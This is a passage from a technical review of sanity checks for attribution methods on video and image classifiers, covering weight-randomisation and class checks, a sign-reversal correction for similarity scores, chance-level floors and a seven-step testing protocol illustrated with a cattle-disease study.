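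The differences between the real methods in the weight check mean very little. In a separate run with the same model and dataset but 120 clips instead of 300, Layer-CAM scored 0.041, MambaLRP 0.048 and READ 0.055. Layer-CAM had the lowest correlation of the three in this run but tied for the highest in the 300-clip run. Trędowicz and colleagues give one figure per setting and don't report the spread over several random draws of the weights, so a reader can't tell how much the figures would vary by chance. Integrated gradients had the lowest correlation of all, 0.01, but also the smallest value of any real method in the last column.

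The class checks separate the methods better, but their result depends on the class chosen for comparison. MambaLRP's maps have a correlation of 0.70 with those for the runner-up class and about −0.09 with those for a random class. The runner-up is often a similar action, such as pushing an object slightly differently, so a correct map may highlight the same hand and object for both. Layer-CAM passed the weight check easily, but its correlation stays at about 0.70 even for a random class, which is harder to justify.

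The Centre control is most useful in the object column. It hits the object in 70% of frames because people tend to film objects in the middle of the picture. That is as often as integrated gradients and more often than Layer-CAM, whose 66% would look like good localisation without this control.

The researchers also fed the model 40 clips of pure noise. These clips contain no action, so any consistent pattern over time must come from the model or the attribution method. MambaLRP's frame scores had a correlation of −0.72 with frame position, meaning that early frames got much more credit. READ's correlation was 0.07, close to the Random control's 0.04. The bias arises because VideoMamba processes the first frame last in the pass that the classifier uses, so its memory of that frame has faded least. On another dataset, READ had the same bias but more weakly than MambaLRP, with a correlation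 of −0.29 compared with −0.51. MambaLRP did well in the weight check, which did not reveal this bias.

### Maps that differ only in sign

Randomising the output layer can reverse every sign in an attribution map, as Sixt and colleagues sometimes saw with LRP. The signed correlation between the maps before and after randomisation is then −1, even though the pattern is unchanged.

A simple correction is to compare the original map a with both the new map b and its sign-reversed copy, and keep the higher similarity:

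corrected similarity = max(s(a, b), s(a, −b))

For Pearson and Spearman correlation, reversing one map only changes the sign of the result, so the corrected value is the correlation's absolute value. SSIM has to be calculated twice, once with the original map and once with the reversed one.

The tester has to take the absolute value of each image's correlation before averaging. If half the images have a correlation of 0.8 and the other half −0.8, the signed correlations average to 0, which looks like a perfect pass, while the absolute values average to 0.8.

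The correction works only when every sign in a map reverses. For (4, −3, 2, −1) and (4, 3, −2, −1), where only two signs differ, the corrected Spearman correlation is still 0.2, while the correlation between the absolute scores is 1. Researchers use "absolute correlation" for both calculations, so they should specify which one they mean. Neither should replace the signed correlation, because a reversal changes the map's meaning for anyone who reads the signs.

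Dropping the minus sign also raises the score that unrelated maps get by chance. This chance score averages about 0.8/√n for n independent cells. For a 16-frame VideoMamba clip with 3,136 patches, that is 0.014, close to the lowest values in the weight check. A Grad-CAM map with a 7 × 7 grid has only 49 cells, so its average is about 0.11. Smooth maps have fewer independent cells than pixels, which raises their chance level further. This is another reason to measure each method's floor instead of assuming it is zero.

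### A short testing protocol

The following steps combine the useful parts of these studies. Most need only a trained model, a few dozen images and the attribution software, but comparing fully trained models requires at least two training runs.

1. Fix the blank value and the baseline before the test, and report them as numbers in the coding that the model receives. For integrated gradients, also report the number of points on the line and how far the scores are from adding up to the change in output. In the weather study, four points recovered 96% of the change for a typical high-error prediction, but some predictions missed by more than 5%, and the researchers recommend eight where computing power allows.

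2. Run the model on the blank input and compare its accuracy with that on real inputs, to check that it needs the input for this task.

3. Randomise the layers that learned the task, including the head, and then the others. Report the result at every stage, because an endpoint can hide a failure like LeGrad's. Repeat with at least five seeds and give the spread. At each stage, also report how many predictions changed.

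4. Calculate the same similarity score for reference pairs. Useful ones are two trained models, two random models, and two different images of the same class. Add control maps that don't use the model, such as an edge detector, a fixed central blob and fresh random noise.

5. Report signed and unsigned scores for each method, and count empty maps separately.

6. Choose the criterion for a pass before looking at the results. For example, a tester could require the score after randomisation to be no higher than the score for two different images. This is strict, since two maps of the same image can have legitimate features in common, so a method that narrowly misses it deserves a closer look instead of an automatic fail.

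7. State what a pass does not show. In particular, it doesn't show that a map marks a lesion.

The cattle study illustrates the last step. Valerio and Ticona shrank each photograph to 16 colored blocks, too coarse to show a blister or a lump, and trained a simple classifier on these images. Its balanced accuracy (the share it got right in each class, averaged across classes) was 52.7%. Guessing would give 33.3%, and the best full network reached 90.6%. The classifier found 65% of the foot-and-mouth cases, probably because many of those photographs are close-ups of a mouth held open by gloved hands.

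If a network relied on the gloves, its maps would highlight them. Those maps would still change completely when a tester randomised the head, so the method would pass. Valerio and Ticona don't claim that their networks relied on gloves. They make no claim about lesions either, because no veterinary specialist assessed the maps. Sathish Kumar and Balaji limit their claims about leaves in the same way. To support a claim about lesions, researchers would need specialists to outline the lesions without seeing the maps. They would also need to score a central blob against the same outlines, because the central blob in the video study hit its target 70% of the time.
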